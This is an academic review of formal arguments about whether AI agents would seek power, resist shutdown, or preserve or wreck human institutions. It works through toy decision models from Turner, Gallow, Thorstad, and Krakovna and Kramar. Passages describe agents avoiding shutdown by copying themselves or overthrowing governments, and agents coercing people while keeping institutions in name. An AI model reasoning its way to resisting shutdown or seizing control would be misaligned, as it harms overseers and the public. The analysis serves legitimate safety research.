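The result that best supports the prediction that agents would preserve institutions concerns decisions with several stages. Gallow distinguishes resolute agents, which pick a complete plan at the start and stick to it, from sophisticated agents, which predict what they will want to do later and choose their first step accordingly. In one of his puzzles, a sophisticated agent gives up 90 paperclips to avoid information that would change its later choice, and ends up with 9 paperclips, while a resolute agent would have 99.

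Resolute and sophisticated agents both tend to keep choices open. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day for ten days. It can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. There are ten plans, one for each prize, and only one takes the first prize. If each prize is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, a resolute agent has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day. A sophisticated agent has the same chance, because it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine.

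Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards power or resources. Some writers define power as having more options, but more options take longer to consider, and having more than others may cause resentment and competition. An agent also may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. A billion dollars would help Gallow, but he doesn't try to make that much because it would take too much time and he might fail. Some people reply that such drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow thinks this assumes something about its desires, because a drawback is simply something an agent doesn't want. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by hoarding resources.

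His other reason is that an act can allow more choices without making them more likely. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most plans start with a round of roulette, so a resolute agent will probably play, although a plan to play ten rounds gives it only a 16% chance of survival. The same bias could lead an agent to gamble with an institution if success would lead to many more decisions.

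### People as a source of options

Gallow's most direct argument against predicting extinction is that "other deliberative agents tend to force more decisions". A future without people might contain few choices, so an agent with a bias towards later choices might have a reason to keep people around.

The argument extends to institutions. An agent that deals with a court may have to decide whether to sue, settle or appeal, and each response from the other side requires a new decision. In a market, the agent can accept or refuse an offer from each trading partner. Adding ten yes-or-no decisions to every path multiplies the number of complete plans by 1,024.

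Gallow offers this only as a possibility. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes his case as primarily negative, meaning that he finds too little support for a tendency to seek power but does not try to prove the opposite. Thorstad applies the argument to disempowerment. This extension goes further than Gallow does, because a conquered population still exists and may force many decisions on its ruler by hiding, petitioning or rebelling.

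People also make the future less predictable, so the bias towards later choices can conflict with the bias against chance. In the forum discussion, Gallow describes the same conflict for power-seeking plans, which are numerous but leave more to chance, and says he has no idea which bias would be stronger.

A small model with invented numbers shows that an agent's choice between keeping the people around it and removing them can be close. If the agent keeps them, they make one of two equally likely moves, and it then chooses between two replies. Each of the four combinations is a separate world. If the agent removes them, it chooses among some number of other worlds and is certain to get the one it picks. Each world's score is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, which meets Gallow's conditions.

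| Worlds available after removing people | Probability that the agent keeps people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 35% |

In the first row, the agent compares a single draw with the average of two numbers, each the better of two draws. That average has an expected value of 2/3, so a single uniform draw falls below it with probability 2/3. In the second row, the agent has four plans if it keeps people, each specifying a reply to every move they could make, and only two if it removes them. It is still slightly more likely to remove them, because it can't control which move they make. If it had three possible replies to each move, it would keep them with probability 58%.

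An agent that cares about options therefore has a reason to keep people only if they give it enough good replies to make up for their unpredictability.

### Does the model leave out resource acquisition?

A reviewer on the forum objected that Gallow's models contain no action that resembles gaining resources or improving technology, so they can't show whether agents would take such actions. The reviewer accepted that, of any two complete plans, each is equally likely to be better, but argued that almost every best plan could still begin by improving technology. In the ten-prize example, taking the first prize is as likely to be best as any other single plan, yet the agent usually waits.

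The reviewer proposed a test case in which the world consists of 1,000 numbers and the agent has a million steps to adjust them. An ordinary adjustment moves one number up or down by 0.01. If the agent first spends a step improving its technology, each later adjustment moves a number by 0.1. The results are certain and the number of available actions stays the same, so neither the bias against chance nor the bias towards later choices applies. The reviewer expected most agents to improve their technology early.

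Gallow replied that he wanted to prove things about every decision, whereas the reviewer had described a particular one, and that he was not confident what a random agent would do in it. But his own assumptions give a fairly clear answer if all the scores follow the same distribution. The agent can choose the improvement or any of 2,000 ordinary adjustments. If each first move leads to equally many histories, and every history is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the probability that the improvement is the best first move is only about 1 in 2,000.

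The reviewer's prediction depends on similar histories having similar scores. If they do, an agent that likes high numbers will usually like higher ones too, and better tools will help it reach them. Other readers of the draft thought Gallow's independence condition was unrealistic for this reason. He defended it as the most natural way to represent complete ignorance and asked critics to suggest a better one.

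The critics are more convincing on this point. An agent that wants paperclips will value two histories with the same number of paperclips about equally, wherever the paperclips are. When desires are structured this way, resources can be useful for many of them, and Gallow's theorems no longer rule out a bias towards acquiring resources. But this structure also weakens the case for preserving institutions. An agent that values a thousand possible contracts about equally gains little more from a market that offers all of them than from a market that offers one.

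### Whose options?

An agent that wants to keep its own options may not let people keep theirs. Suppose the agent in the small model could keep people and also dictate their move. It could then choose among all four combinations of move and reply, and the best of four uniform draws averages 4/5. If people choose for themselves, the agent can expect only 2/3. If the agent doesn't care how their move came about, dictating it is at least as good as letting people choose under every reward function. If a dictated move counts as a different world, as in Gallow's model, the agent still has a 73% chance of preferring to dictate.

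An agent like this might preserve institutions while removing most of what makes them valuable to people. For example, it might keep the courts open to its own lawsuits while making sure nobody could sue it, or preserve a supply chain while taking away the suppliers' right to refuse its orders.

One reply is that coercion destroys some of the options people provide. A frightened adviser may not give honest advice, and an agent can't order an invention it hasn't thought of. If dictating people's moves left the agent with two worlds to choose from instead of four, the agent would leave people free with a probability of 47%, as in the second row of the table. An agent's wish for options therefore protects people's freedom only to the extent that the agent needs things from them that it can't get by force.

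## The case that the theorems predict neither

The forecasts of takeover and of preservation both infer what real agents will do from what most possible goals would favour. Thorstad gives the fullest argument against that inference in his June 2026 paper. He discusses only the forecast that AI agents would disempower humanity, but much of his argument applies equally to the forecast that they would preserve institutions.

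### Three claims about power

Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence and adds a third, which a forecast of catastrophe needs:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make agents more likely to achieve their goals, for many goals and in many situations.
- Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

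Even Goal Realization is incomplete, because Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Thorstad concentrates on the other two claims, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This example shows that Bostrom was wrong to infer Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is an even stronger claim. Most people pursue money, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because most people don't find it appealing.

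In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney defends a general tendency to seek power but does not try to defend the whole argument for catastrophe. In his account, some of an agent's options cannot be ranked by how much power they give, which limits what the tendency can predict.

The bank example weakens informal arguments more than it weakens the theorems. In the model of Turner and colleagues, the reward function already includes the agent's views on robbery or the law. If seizing control is optimal under that function, the agent has taken the drawbacks into account and will do it. It remains doubtful whether AI agents will have reward functions like that.

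Predicting that agents will preserve institutions requires three similar claims. Courts could be useful for many goals without many agents choosing to maintain them, and an agent that does maintain them might stop once it could gain more by wrecking them. Thorstad leaves banks alone partly because he values the rule of law, but an agent that values courts only for the options they provide lacks that reason to respect them when they get in its way.

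### Premise shifting

Thorstad's first objection to the 2021 theorems is that they support a different claim from the one a forecast of catastrophe needs. He calls this premise shifting. He says the theorems most directly support the claim that an agent will probably resist being switched off if achieving its goals would permanently disempower humanity. This is a good answer to someone who thinks we could simply switch off a dangerous agent. But it assumes that agents would have dangerous goals, which is what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit was supposed to show.

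Turner and colleagues could try to close the gap by arguing that an agent has to take resources from people to keep its options open and to stop people from closing them. Thorstad replies that agents might value options, as humans do, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. Turner and colleagues could instead appeal to the tendency to seek POWER, but an agent might seek POWER to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

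Thorstad's version of the shutdown claim is narrower than the theorem, which also covers agents with harmless goals. An agent that wants to save whales can't do so once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to interfere with anyone who could switch it off. This could lead to conflict with people even if the agent's goals aren't hostile to them. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if agents believed they had to completely disempower humanity to prevent shutdown.

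However, the theorem gives no reason to expect one way of avoiding shutdown rather than another. An agent could persuade its operator to wait or copy itself to another computer. It could also ask a court for an injunction, which relies on an institution, or overthrow the government, which destroys one.

### Motivational inertness

Thorstad also objects to the swapping argument itself. He imagines an agent in the world with three exits. It gives shutdown a reward of 3 and every other state at most 2, so it shuts itself down. If the 3 were moved to one of the right-hand states, the agent would go right. But it acts on the rewards it has, so its behavior isn't affected by the fact that most reshuffled versions would keep it running. Thorstad calls this the motivational inertness of the swaps.

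Thorstad then considers how the swaps could matter. If an agent whose rewards favour shutdown could easily have ended up with one of the swapped versions under a slightly different design or training, we should expect many agents like it to avoid shutdown. He tests this idea on himself. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a man who thinks robbery mildly good and helping terrible. Thorstad doesn't believe he could easily have become that man, even with different parents, genes and upbringing.

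Adding more crimes makes the problem worse for the counting argument. Thorstad also considers blackmailing the lady, at −150, and murdering her, at −500. With only helping and robbing available, one of the two possible assignments favours a crime. With all four acts, 18 of the 24 do. But nobody becomes more likely to commit a crime because there are more crimes to choose from. (His Dreamland example, in which adding harmless states reverses the count, raises a related problem.)

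In the ten-outcome example, six agents in ten seize control and nine in ten avoid wrecking institutions. Both figures are calculated by treating every reassignment of the rewards as equally likely. Anyone who rejects the first figure because real goals are not reassigned at random must also reject the second.

The street example depends on our already knowing that genes and upbringing make most people unwilling to rob old ladies. The two sides disagree about whether training does the same for AI agents. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. As evidence, he describes a test of GPT-4o, a language model he calls far from the best. He told it to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect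 every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

This shows that the model can recognise an obvious wrong when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do during a long task. Thorstad himself separates moral understanding from moral motivation in his 2024 paper, though he thinks the other side must show that the motivation would be missing. His complaint there about "designer neutrality" is more convincing. Turner and colleagues make almost no assumptions about who designs an agent or how, so their results show at most that designers need to use some judgement, not what will happen when they do.

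### Retargetable agents

Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend their theory from optimal policies to the policies that real systems learn. Turner and Tadepalli made some progress on this by showing that the swapping argument works whenever the process that produces an agent's behaviour has a setting that can be changed to redirect that behaviour. The agent doesn't need to be optimal, or even to have a goal.

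One of their examples is a Pac-Man player controlled by a number from 1 to 6. He walks into the ghost if the number is 1 and survives if it is any of the other five, though he isn't maximising anything. A player who walks into the ghost whatever the number is cannot be redirected, so the theorem doesn't apply to him.

A process is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a single way of reshuffling its settings turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. The swapping argument then applies to settings just as it did to reward functions, so most settings favour B. The analyst can restrict the theorem to a list of plausible settings, as long as the list includes the reshuffled settings.

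For a trained system, the setting might be the reward function that engineers use, and the process is training. Turner and Tadepalli expect more powerful training methods to be more retargetable, because a useful general system is one that people can direct towards many tasks. On this view, the flexibility that makes AI agents useful also makes most settings favour the larger set of outcomes.

This is a good answer to the complaint that no real agent is optimal, but not to Thorstad's objection about swaps. "Most settings" still means most reshuffled versions, and engineers don't choose among these at random. If they can steer an agent towards almost any outcome, they can steer it towards one in the smaller set. The theorem would be a forecast if we also knew that engineers' mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the reshuffled versions, but Turner and Tadepalli don't show this.

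Their discussion of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* shows how much depends on how outcomes are grouped. The player's first move can be down, left, right, up or a jump. If the agent chooses the move with the highest immediate reward, most reward functions favour one of the four moves other than down, and by the same reasoning most favour one of the four moves other than jumping. Neither result concerns power. The argument concerns power only if an agent needs more power to reach the larger set, as Pac-Man has to stay alive to reach the fruit.

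The theorem would apply to institutions only if, in the training process, one reshuffling turned every reward function that produces a law-abiding agent into one that produces an agent that seizes control. Training an agent mostly to imitate law-abiding clerks might not meet this condition, and neither might training that produces agents too weak to seize anything. Turner and Tadepalli offer no argument about courts, markets or governments. They mention agents taking power from humanity, but qualify this with "we speculate".

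### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, respond more directly to the complaint that nobody picks an agent's goal from all possible goals. They consider only goals that are compatible with the agent's training. A reward function is compatible if the action the agent learned to take in each state it visited during training is the best one under that function.

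One example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent learns to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the training is compatible with either goal, getting the coin or reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a state it has never visited, where one action leads to shutdown. They assume that the agent cannot get from there back to any state it saw in training. The rewards of the states ahead therefore did not affect its behaviour in training, so swapping two of them gives another goal that fits the training equally well.

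The exchange swaps the rewards of the shutdown state and a state to which the agent can keep returning. In the model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Suppose γ is 0.9, shutdown is worth 8, and the agent can stay forever in a state worth 0.5. Shutting down earns 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, while staying earns 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutting down earns 0.45 and staying earns 72, so the agent keeps running.

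The exchange works for any state that the agent can revisit often enough for the discounted number of visits to that state to exceed one. If there are n such states, at least n compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown for every one that favours accepting it. If training picks a compatible goal at random, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1), ignoring ties. This lower bound is 75% for three states and 90% for nine.

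Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and hope later work will relax them. Besides a randomly chosen goal and a completely new situation, they assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that it is patient, that the world has finitely many states and actions, and that no reward is negative. If rewards can be negative, exchanging the two states' rewards may not make the agent avoid shutdown. Suppose shutdown is worth −1 and the other state −2. An agent with a γ of 0.9 loses 0.9 by shutting down and 18 by staying. After the exchange, it loses 1.8 by shutting down and 9 by staying, so it shuts down in both cases.

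Giving the shutdown reward only once also has a large effect. Suppose there is one other state, γ is 0.9, and both rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that the agent accepts shutdown is then only 5%. It would be 50% if the agent received the shutdown reward on every step, as it does in the 2021 model. Much of the agent's avoidance of shutdown in this case comes from how the model represents shutdown, not from what training leaves undetermined.

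The most doubtful assumption is that an agent picks its goal at random from all those compatible with its training. The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal, but it was a simple and recognisable one. Training didn't give the agent arbitrary preferences about places it had never seen. The example is therefore good evidence that training can leave an agent's goal ambiguous, but not that the agent picks its goal at random.

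### Extending the result to institutions

Krakovna and Kramar's result is only about shutdown. Any action in the new state other than shutting down counts as avoiding shutdown, whether the agent obeys the law or overthrows the government. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad therefore groups their result with those about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not with those about pursuing power.

Their method could be extended to institutions, but its assumption that the agent faces a completely new situation fits them badly. An agent may never experience its own shutdown in training, but an agent trained for office work would probably deal with contracts, prices and rules all the time. Training could then fix its rewards for some of the outcomes in which institutions survive.

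In the ten-outcome example, suppose training has fixed the rewards of the three end states with institutions, and the best of them is worth 0.9. The other seven rewards are still random. The agent keeps institutions only if all seven are below 0.9, which has a probability of 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

| What training has settled (assumed) | Institutions kept | Control seized | Institutions wrecked |
|---|---|---|---|
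| Nothing about any of the ten end states | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| The best "kept" end state is worth 0.9 | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| The same, and no other end state is worth more than 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the agent has learned to value life under institutions highly but has learned nothing about takeover, and it still seizes control almost as often as it keeps institutions. In the third row, it has also learned to place a low value on outcomes it has never experienced. The forecast therefore depends on how training carries over to new situations, and neither reply contains a theory of that.

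### Turner's later assessment

Turner has since sharply criticized his own results. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Markov decision processes), his blog post explaining the optimal-policy theorems. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training, and added that his work with Tadepalli had treated them more realistically.

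By March 2024 he had turned against both papers. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" means existential risk), he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems, and in a footnote he called the two papers "irrelevant counting arguments". His main reason is that rewards in modern training control how strongly each experience changes a neural network. They don't have to become the network's goals, so a count of reward functions is not a count of the goals agents are likely to have.

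In the essay, Turner also quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope against counting arguments in general. Researchers have trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers by showing it only some of the possible sums. A huge number of functions give the right answers for those sums, and nearly all of them get most of the others wrong. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new sums, but it learns to add.

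Belrose and Pope were criticising a different argument, which holds that training is likely to produce AI systems that secretly scheme against people because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. But their example is a serious problem for Krakovna and Kramar, who also assume a random choice among everything that fits the training. Without that assumption, they can't derive the figure of n/(n + 1). This doesn't mean that trained agents would accept shutdown, because training might favour goals that lead them to resist it, and the theorems can't establish whether it does.

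Turner still sees dangers in AI. His essay leaves out systems that people deliberately train to act on their own. When a reader asked about training powerful systems for a very long time on the outcomes they achieve, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". He also worries about states misusing AI, and about opaque automated systems and their owners accumulating power and wealth. These are threats to institutions, but he bases his concern on what people may choose to build and do, not on his theorems.

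## Whether the agent keeps its options or spends them

The forecast that agents would preserve institutions assumes that they would want to keep their options open, but the agents in the theorems don't. Each knows its reward function from the start and pursues whatever that function ranks highest. Only the observer doesn't know the goal, and so averages over many possible goals. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner describes POWER as a view from behind this observer's "veil of ignorance" about the reward function.

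*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an early version of their paper, gives an example based on a textbook world with eleven end states. If one of these represents shutdown, fully patient agents avoid it under 10/11 of reward functions. This fraction measures an observer's uncertainty about the agent's reward function. The agent itself doesn't hesitate, and under the remaining 1/11 of reward functions it goes straight to shutdown.

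### A patient agent can only lose POWER

In the ten-outcome example, the agent can initially reach all ten end states, so its POWER is 10/11, or about 0.91. If it seizes control, it can reach only six, and its POWER falls to about 0.86. It then settles in one of the six, where its POWER is 1/2, the same as in permanent shutdown. Seizing control "seeks POWER" only in the sense that the other two branches would reduce the agent's POWER more.

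Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for worlds without chance. If a fully patient agent can get from one state to another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second, because the agent can reach everything from the first that it can reach from the second. A fully patient agent therefore can't accumulate POWER in this model, contrary to the suggestion Thorstad considers, that agents "accumulate power by preserving options". A less patient agent can gain POWER by moving closer to a choice it would otherwise have to wait for.

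The agent usually doesn't preserve its POWER for long. Turner compares agents to consumers, who earn money in order to spend it. In one of his examples, a patient agent could stay where it is and keep six end states within reach. No other move would give it more POWER, but he thinks staying put would rarely be optimal. He also describes a game of tic-tac-toe in which the agent stays in the final position forever. At one point, only one move keeps the game going, and it leaves five final positions possible. That move is best for 50% of goals, and each of the moves that end the game is best for 10%. An agent that prolongs the game wants one of those five final positions, and it will end the game once it can get there.

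So the theorems predict where agents end up. They don't imply that an agent will keep its options open along the way, and an agent that leaves a court intact this year may still be following a plan that ends with the court destroyed.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

Turner's results at first led him to the stronger conclusion that agents seek out the future states with the most power. His co-author Rohin Shah and the researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with this reading, and Turner corrected it in a blog post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*.

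In the post's example, which Shah suggested, you can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. After trade school you can still go to college. Trade school gives you more power because it leaves all three careers open, while college leaves only two. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, you go straight to college two-thirds of the time. Turner wrote that this example "kills any hope" of a theorem that agents seek out the most powerful future states.

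The appendix to the 2021 paper describes a small world with the same structure, where the action that leads to more POWER is less likely to be optimal. If the agent goes north, it reaches a state where it can stay forever or move on to a second state. If it goes north-east, it directly reaches the second state, which leads to two other end states. With uniform rewards, a fully patient agent goes north only if the northern state is the best of the three end states, which has a probability of 1/3. Otherwise it goes north-east, because going through the northern state would only delay it.

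The northern state nevertheless has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, because its POWER includes the two end states that the agent could have reached without going north. For two-thirds of reward functions, the northern position is no better than the north-eastern one, since the agent can reach the best end state from either. For the remaining third, it is better by an average of 1/4, the expected gap between the best and second-best of three uniform draws. Averaged over all reward functions, this gain is 1/12, the difference between 3/4 and 2/3.

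This world doesn't contradict the later theorem about actions, because that theorem covers only actions that lead into separate parts of the world, and the two routes here overlap. The theorem about end states gives the right answer, since two of the three end states lie to the north-east.

Turner's original mistake concerned a theorem about how much each set of futures contributes to the POWER of the starting state. A set's contribution is the probability that it contains the best future, multiplied by the average reward when it does. In the appendix world, going north contributes 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and going north-east contributes 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The more probable action does have the larger contribution, but Turner called the result "a bit tautological" because the probability was already part of the calculation.

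Taking power can also be a detour for an agent among institutions. Suppose an agent can reach nine end states by seizing control, and seven of them by leaving institutions alone. Its POWER is 0.90 after a seizure and 0.875 otherwise. But if seizing control takes any extra time, seven in nine such agents have no reason to do it, because they can reach their preferred end state without it. To forecast a seizure, we need to know how many outcomes an agent can reach only by seizing control, not just that control would give it more power.

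### Option value in economics

Economists have studied a decision-maker that is itself uncertain. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness that nobody could restore afterwards. They found that preserving it has extra value if people may later learn more about its benefits. The OECD, which credits the idea to them and to work by Henry in the same year, calls this extra value "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Here, "option value" means quasi-option value. It requires uncertainty, an irreversible act and a chance to learn.

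For example, suppose an irreversible act is worth either +10 or −10, with equal probability, and waiting costs 1.

| What the agent does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Acts now | 0 |
| Waits, learns which it is, and acts only if the act is worth +10 | 4 |
| Waits but learns nothing | −1 |

In the second row, the agent gets 10 in half of the cases and 0 in the other half, which averages 5 before subtracting 1 for waiting. In the third row, the agent faces the same gamble as before and has lost 1 by waiting, with no benefit. The information can sometimes be wrong, but it must be right more than 60% of the time for waiting to be worthwhile.

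Whether waiting is better also depends on how sure the agent already is. If it is 80% sure that the act is worth +10, acting now is worth 6 on average and waiting to find out is worth 7. So an agent may do best to postpone an act even when it expects the act to turn out well. At 90% both options are worth 8, and a more confident agent acts at once.

Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that option value cannot exceed the value of the information in the whole decision. The agents in the power-seeking theorems know their goals and how the world works, so they have nothing useful to learn before choosing, and their option value is zero however many options they have. Hanemann adds that some of his conclusions change when development is a matter of degree. This may matter for institutions, which an agent could weaken gradually.

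In the economic model, Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value*. If an agent could learn what governing is like only by governing, it would not learn this by waiting.

*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) deals with uncertainty about future preferences, the closest economic parallel to an agent being unsure of its goal. Uncertainty about preferences, too, can be a powerful motive for conservation.

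### An agent that doesn't know its own goal

The ten-outcome example can be changed so that the agent, like the observer, doesn't know its rewards at first. What it should do depends on when it learns them.

| When the agent learns its rewards | Best first move | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | Enter the branch with its favourite end state (control in 60% of cases) | 0.91 |
| While it waits at the start | Wait, if this costs less than about 0.05 | 0.91 minus the cost |
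| After it has entered a branch | Seize control | 0.86 |
| Never | No preference | 0.50 |

The second and third rows both describe an agent that is unsure of its goal, but their forecasts are opposite. If the agent can learn its goal before it commits, it leaves institutions in place while it waits. If it must commit first, it always seizes control, because that branch has the most POWER. It is then more dangerous to institutions than an agent that knows its goal, which seizes control in only 60% of cases. Uncertainty about goals is therefore a reason to expect preservation only if the agent expects to learn in time and loses less than 0.05 by waiting. That limit is the difference in POWER between the starting state and the control branch.

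Turner and colleagues describe another agent with a real motive to seek POWER. It receives one task after another from a known distribution, has as much free time as it needs between tasks, and can get from any state to any other. Its best policy is to spend its free time moving to the state with the most POWER, because it can expect to do best on the next task if it starts there.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Turner agreed that maximising power in the real world would mean gathering a lot of generally useful resources. He wouldn't want a real-world AI system to do this by default, but he thought maximising power could work in small simulated worlds where the main danger is breaking things. In one such world, an agent can push a box into a corner and be unable to get it back out, or take a slightly longer path around the box. An agent that maximises its power would take the longer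 path.

Filan suggested that an agent might maintain the power it has rather than seek more. Turner thought this was probably better, but that both kinds of agent would fail a test involving a sushi conveyor belt. The agent gets the same reward whatever it does, and the sushi falls off the end of the belt if it does nothing, so the test shows whether the agent will interfere when it isn't rewarded for doing so. Turner expected both kinds to stop the sushi from falling, because letting it fall would rule out some possible futures.

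### What each agent would do to institutions

An agent that is sure of its goal has a reason to preserve an institution only while its plan needs that institution. If it needs a court to enforce a contract, it has a reason to keep the court until the other side pays. After that, it will leave the court alone only if wrecking it or taking it over wouldn't help with the rest of the plan. Even if the agent had many options at the start, that gives it no reason to protect the ones it doesn't intend to use.

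An agent that expects to learn more about its goal has a reason to postpone irreversible acts. These include seizing control as well as wrecking institutions, because both rule out some outcomes for good. If the agent could later hand control back and restore what was there before, it would have less reason to wait. Its restraint also lasts only while it could still learn something that would change its choice. In the ten-outcome example, once the waiting agent has learned its rewards, it seizes control in 60% of cases, the same share as an agent that knew them from the start.

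Such an agent might also object to irreversible decisions that people make, such as when a court dissolves a company, a government abolishes an agency or an operator shuts down a machine for good. An agent that keeps a court intact to protect its own options could, for the same reason, try to stop the court from dissolving a company.

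## How the discount rate changes the prediction

The agents in the ten-outcome example were fully patient, so they cared only about where they finished. A less patient agent also cares about the rewards it gets on the way. To include these, suppose each branch begins with an entrance state, where the agent spends one step before it moves to an end state and stays there. Each entrance state has its own reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 like those of the end states.

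### From the next step to the distant future

At a discount rate of exactly 0, only the present state's reward counts, which the agent can't change. Turner and colleagues therefore define this case by letting γ shrink towards 0, so that the next reward outweighs everything after it. Such an agent picks the branch whose entrance has the highest reward. With three entrances, it picks each branch a third of the time, even though one leads to six end states and another to only one. It therefore wrecks institutions as often as it keeps them.

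At higher rates, the agent picks the branch with the highest value of

(1 − γ) × entrance reward + γ × best end-state reward in the branch

| Discount rate γ | Institutions kept | Institutions wrecked | Control seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 16% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Approaching 1 | 30% | 10% | 60% |

Patience makes agents less likely to wreck institutions and more likely to seize control, which is the largest branch. Short-sighted agents keep institutions, wreck them and seize control equally often. Patient agents keep institutions three times as often as they wreck them, but seize control twice as often as they keep institutions. The share that keeps institutions hardly changes, because the fall in wrecking is almost entirely matched by a rise in seizing control.

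Each entrance's POWER stays the same whatever the discount rate. A short-sighted agent therefore faces the same differences in POWER as a patient one, but those differences have almost no effect on its choice.

The 2019 version of the paper by Turner and colleagues analyses a smaller world in which one route leads straight to an end state and the other leads to a fork with two end states. With uniform rewards, the first route is best with probability (3 − γ)/6, which falls from 1/2 to 1/3 as γ rises from 0 to 1 and the agent becomes more patient. That version also proves that, for rewards drawn independently from one continuous distribution, no course of action is favoured over another if no reward function's optimal policy changes with γ. An optimal policy can change with γ only where an agent can give up a reward now for a larger one later.

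### Results that hold at every discount rate

The 2021 theorems about states and actions with more options hold no matter how patient the agent is. They compare complete futures, including every state the agent visits and when it gets there. Turner and colleagues say the symmetries these theorems require are hard to satisfy.

The ten-outcome example does satisfy them, because the swap between the "kept" and control branches can include their entrances. So seizing control does at least as well for most reward functions at any γ, which is consistent with the table.

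A delay would break this symmetry. Suppose seizing control took ten more steps than settling down with institutions. Relabelling states could not then turn a future that settles on the second step into one that settles on the twelfth. The results that hold for every discount rate would therefore not apply, even though seizing control would still leave twice as many end states reachable.

### Agents that care only about the long run

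Turner and colleagues avoid the problem of timing by considering agents with a discount rate of exactly 1. Total reward is usually infinite at this rate, so these agents maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. Temporary events have no effect on that average, so such an agent would accept a thousand years of chaos for a slightly better permanent outcome.

Such an agent's choices depend on the proportion of time it would spend in each state in the long run. A recurrent state distribution lists these proportions. An agent that settles in an end state spends 100% of its time there in the long run, while one that alternates between two states spends half its time in each. These distributions also cover worlds with chance. If a market is calm two-thirds of the time and in crisis the other third, and the agent's reward is 0.9 in calm and 0.3 in crisis, its long-run average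 reward is 0.7.

Theorem 6.13 of the 2021 paper compares two sets of these distributions, both available from the agent's starting state. It has two conditions:

- The larger set must contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one, where the relabelling swaps states in pairs.
- No state that appears in either set may appear in any other distribution that could be uniquely best.

If both conditions hold, average-reward agents are, for most reward functions, at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. The second condition ensures that swapping the rewards doesn't change the average reward of the other distributions. If the larger set also contains an extra distribution that could be uniquely best, the reverse is false.

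This theorem applies however many extra steps it takes to seize control, because it compares only where agents can end up. Turner and colleagues think it covers many of the environments that researchers use to train agents, which tend to have a regular layout. If an agent can move freely among three similar rooms, for example, its long-run distributions divide into three matching groups, one for each room. Turner repeats the theorem in his 2022 thesis, again for average-reward agents.

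The theorem applies to more worlds because it doesn't cover what the agent does before settling into its long-run behavior. For example, a robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room forever may still pass through the middle.

### When seizing control takes time

An agent with a discount rate γ below 1 loses some value by waiting. In an example from the 2019 paper, one position lets the agent choose from two end states on the next step, while another makes it wait a step and then choose from three. When rewards are uniformly distributed, the second position has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

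The same paper gives a formula for longer delays. If an agent has to pass through d steps with no choices before it reaches a state, its POWER at the beginning is

(1 − γᵈ) × average reward of one state + γᵈ × POWER of the state it reaches

Suppose an agent in the ten-outcome example can use institutions at once, with a POWER of 3/4, but needs d steps to seize control. The steps on the way have an average reward of 1/2, and control has a POWER of 6/7. Seizing control has the higher average value if

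(1 − γᵈ)/2 + 6γᵈ/7 > 3/4

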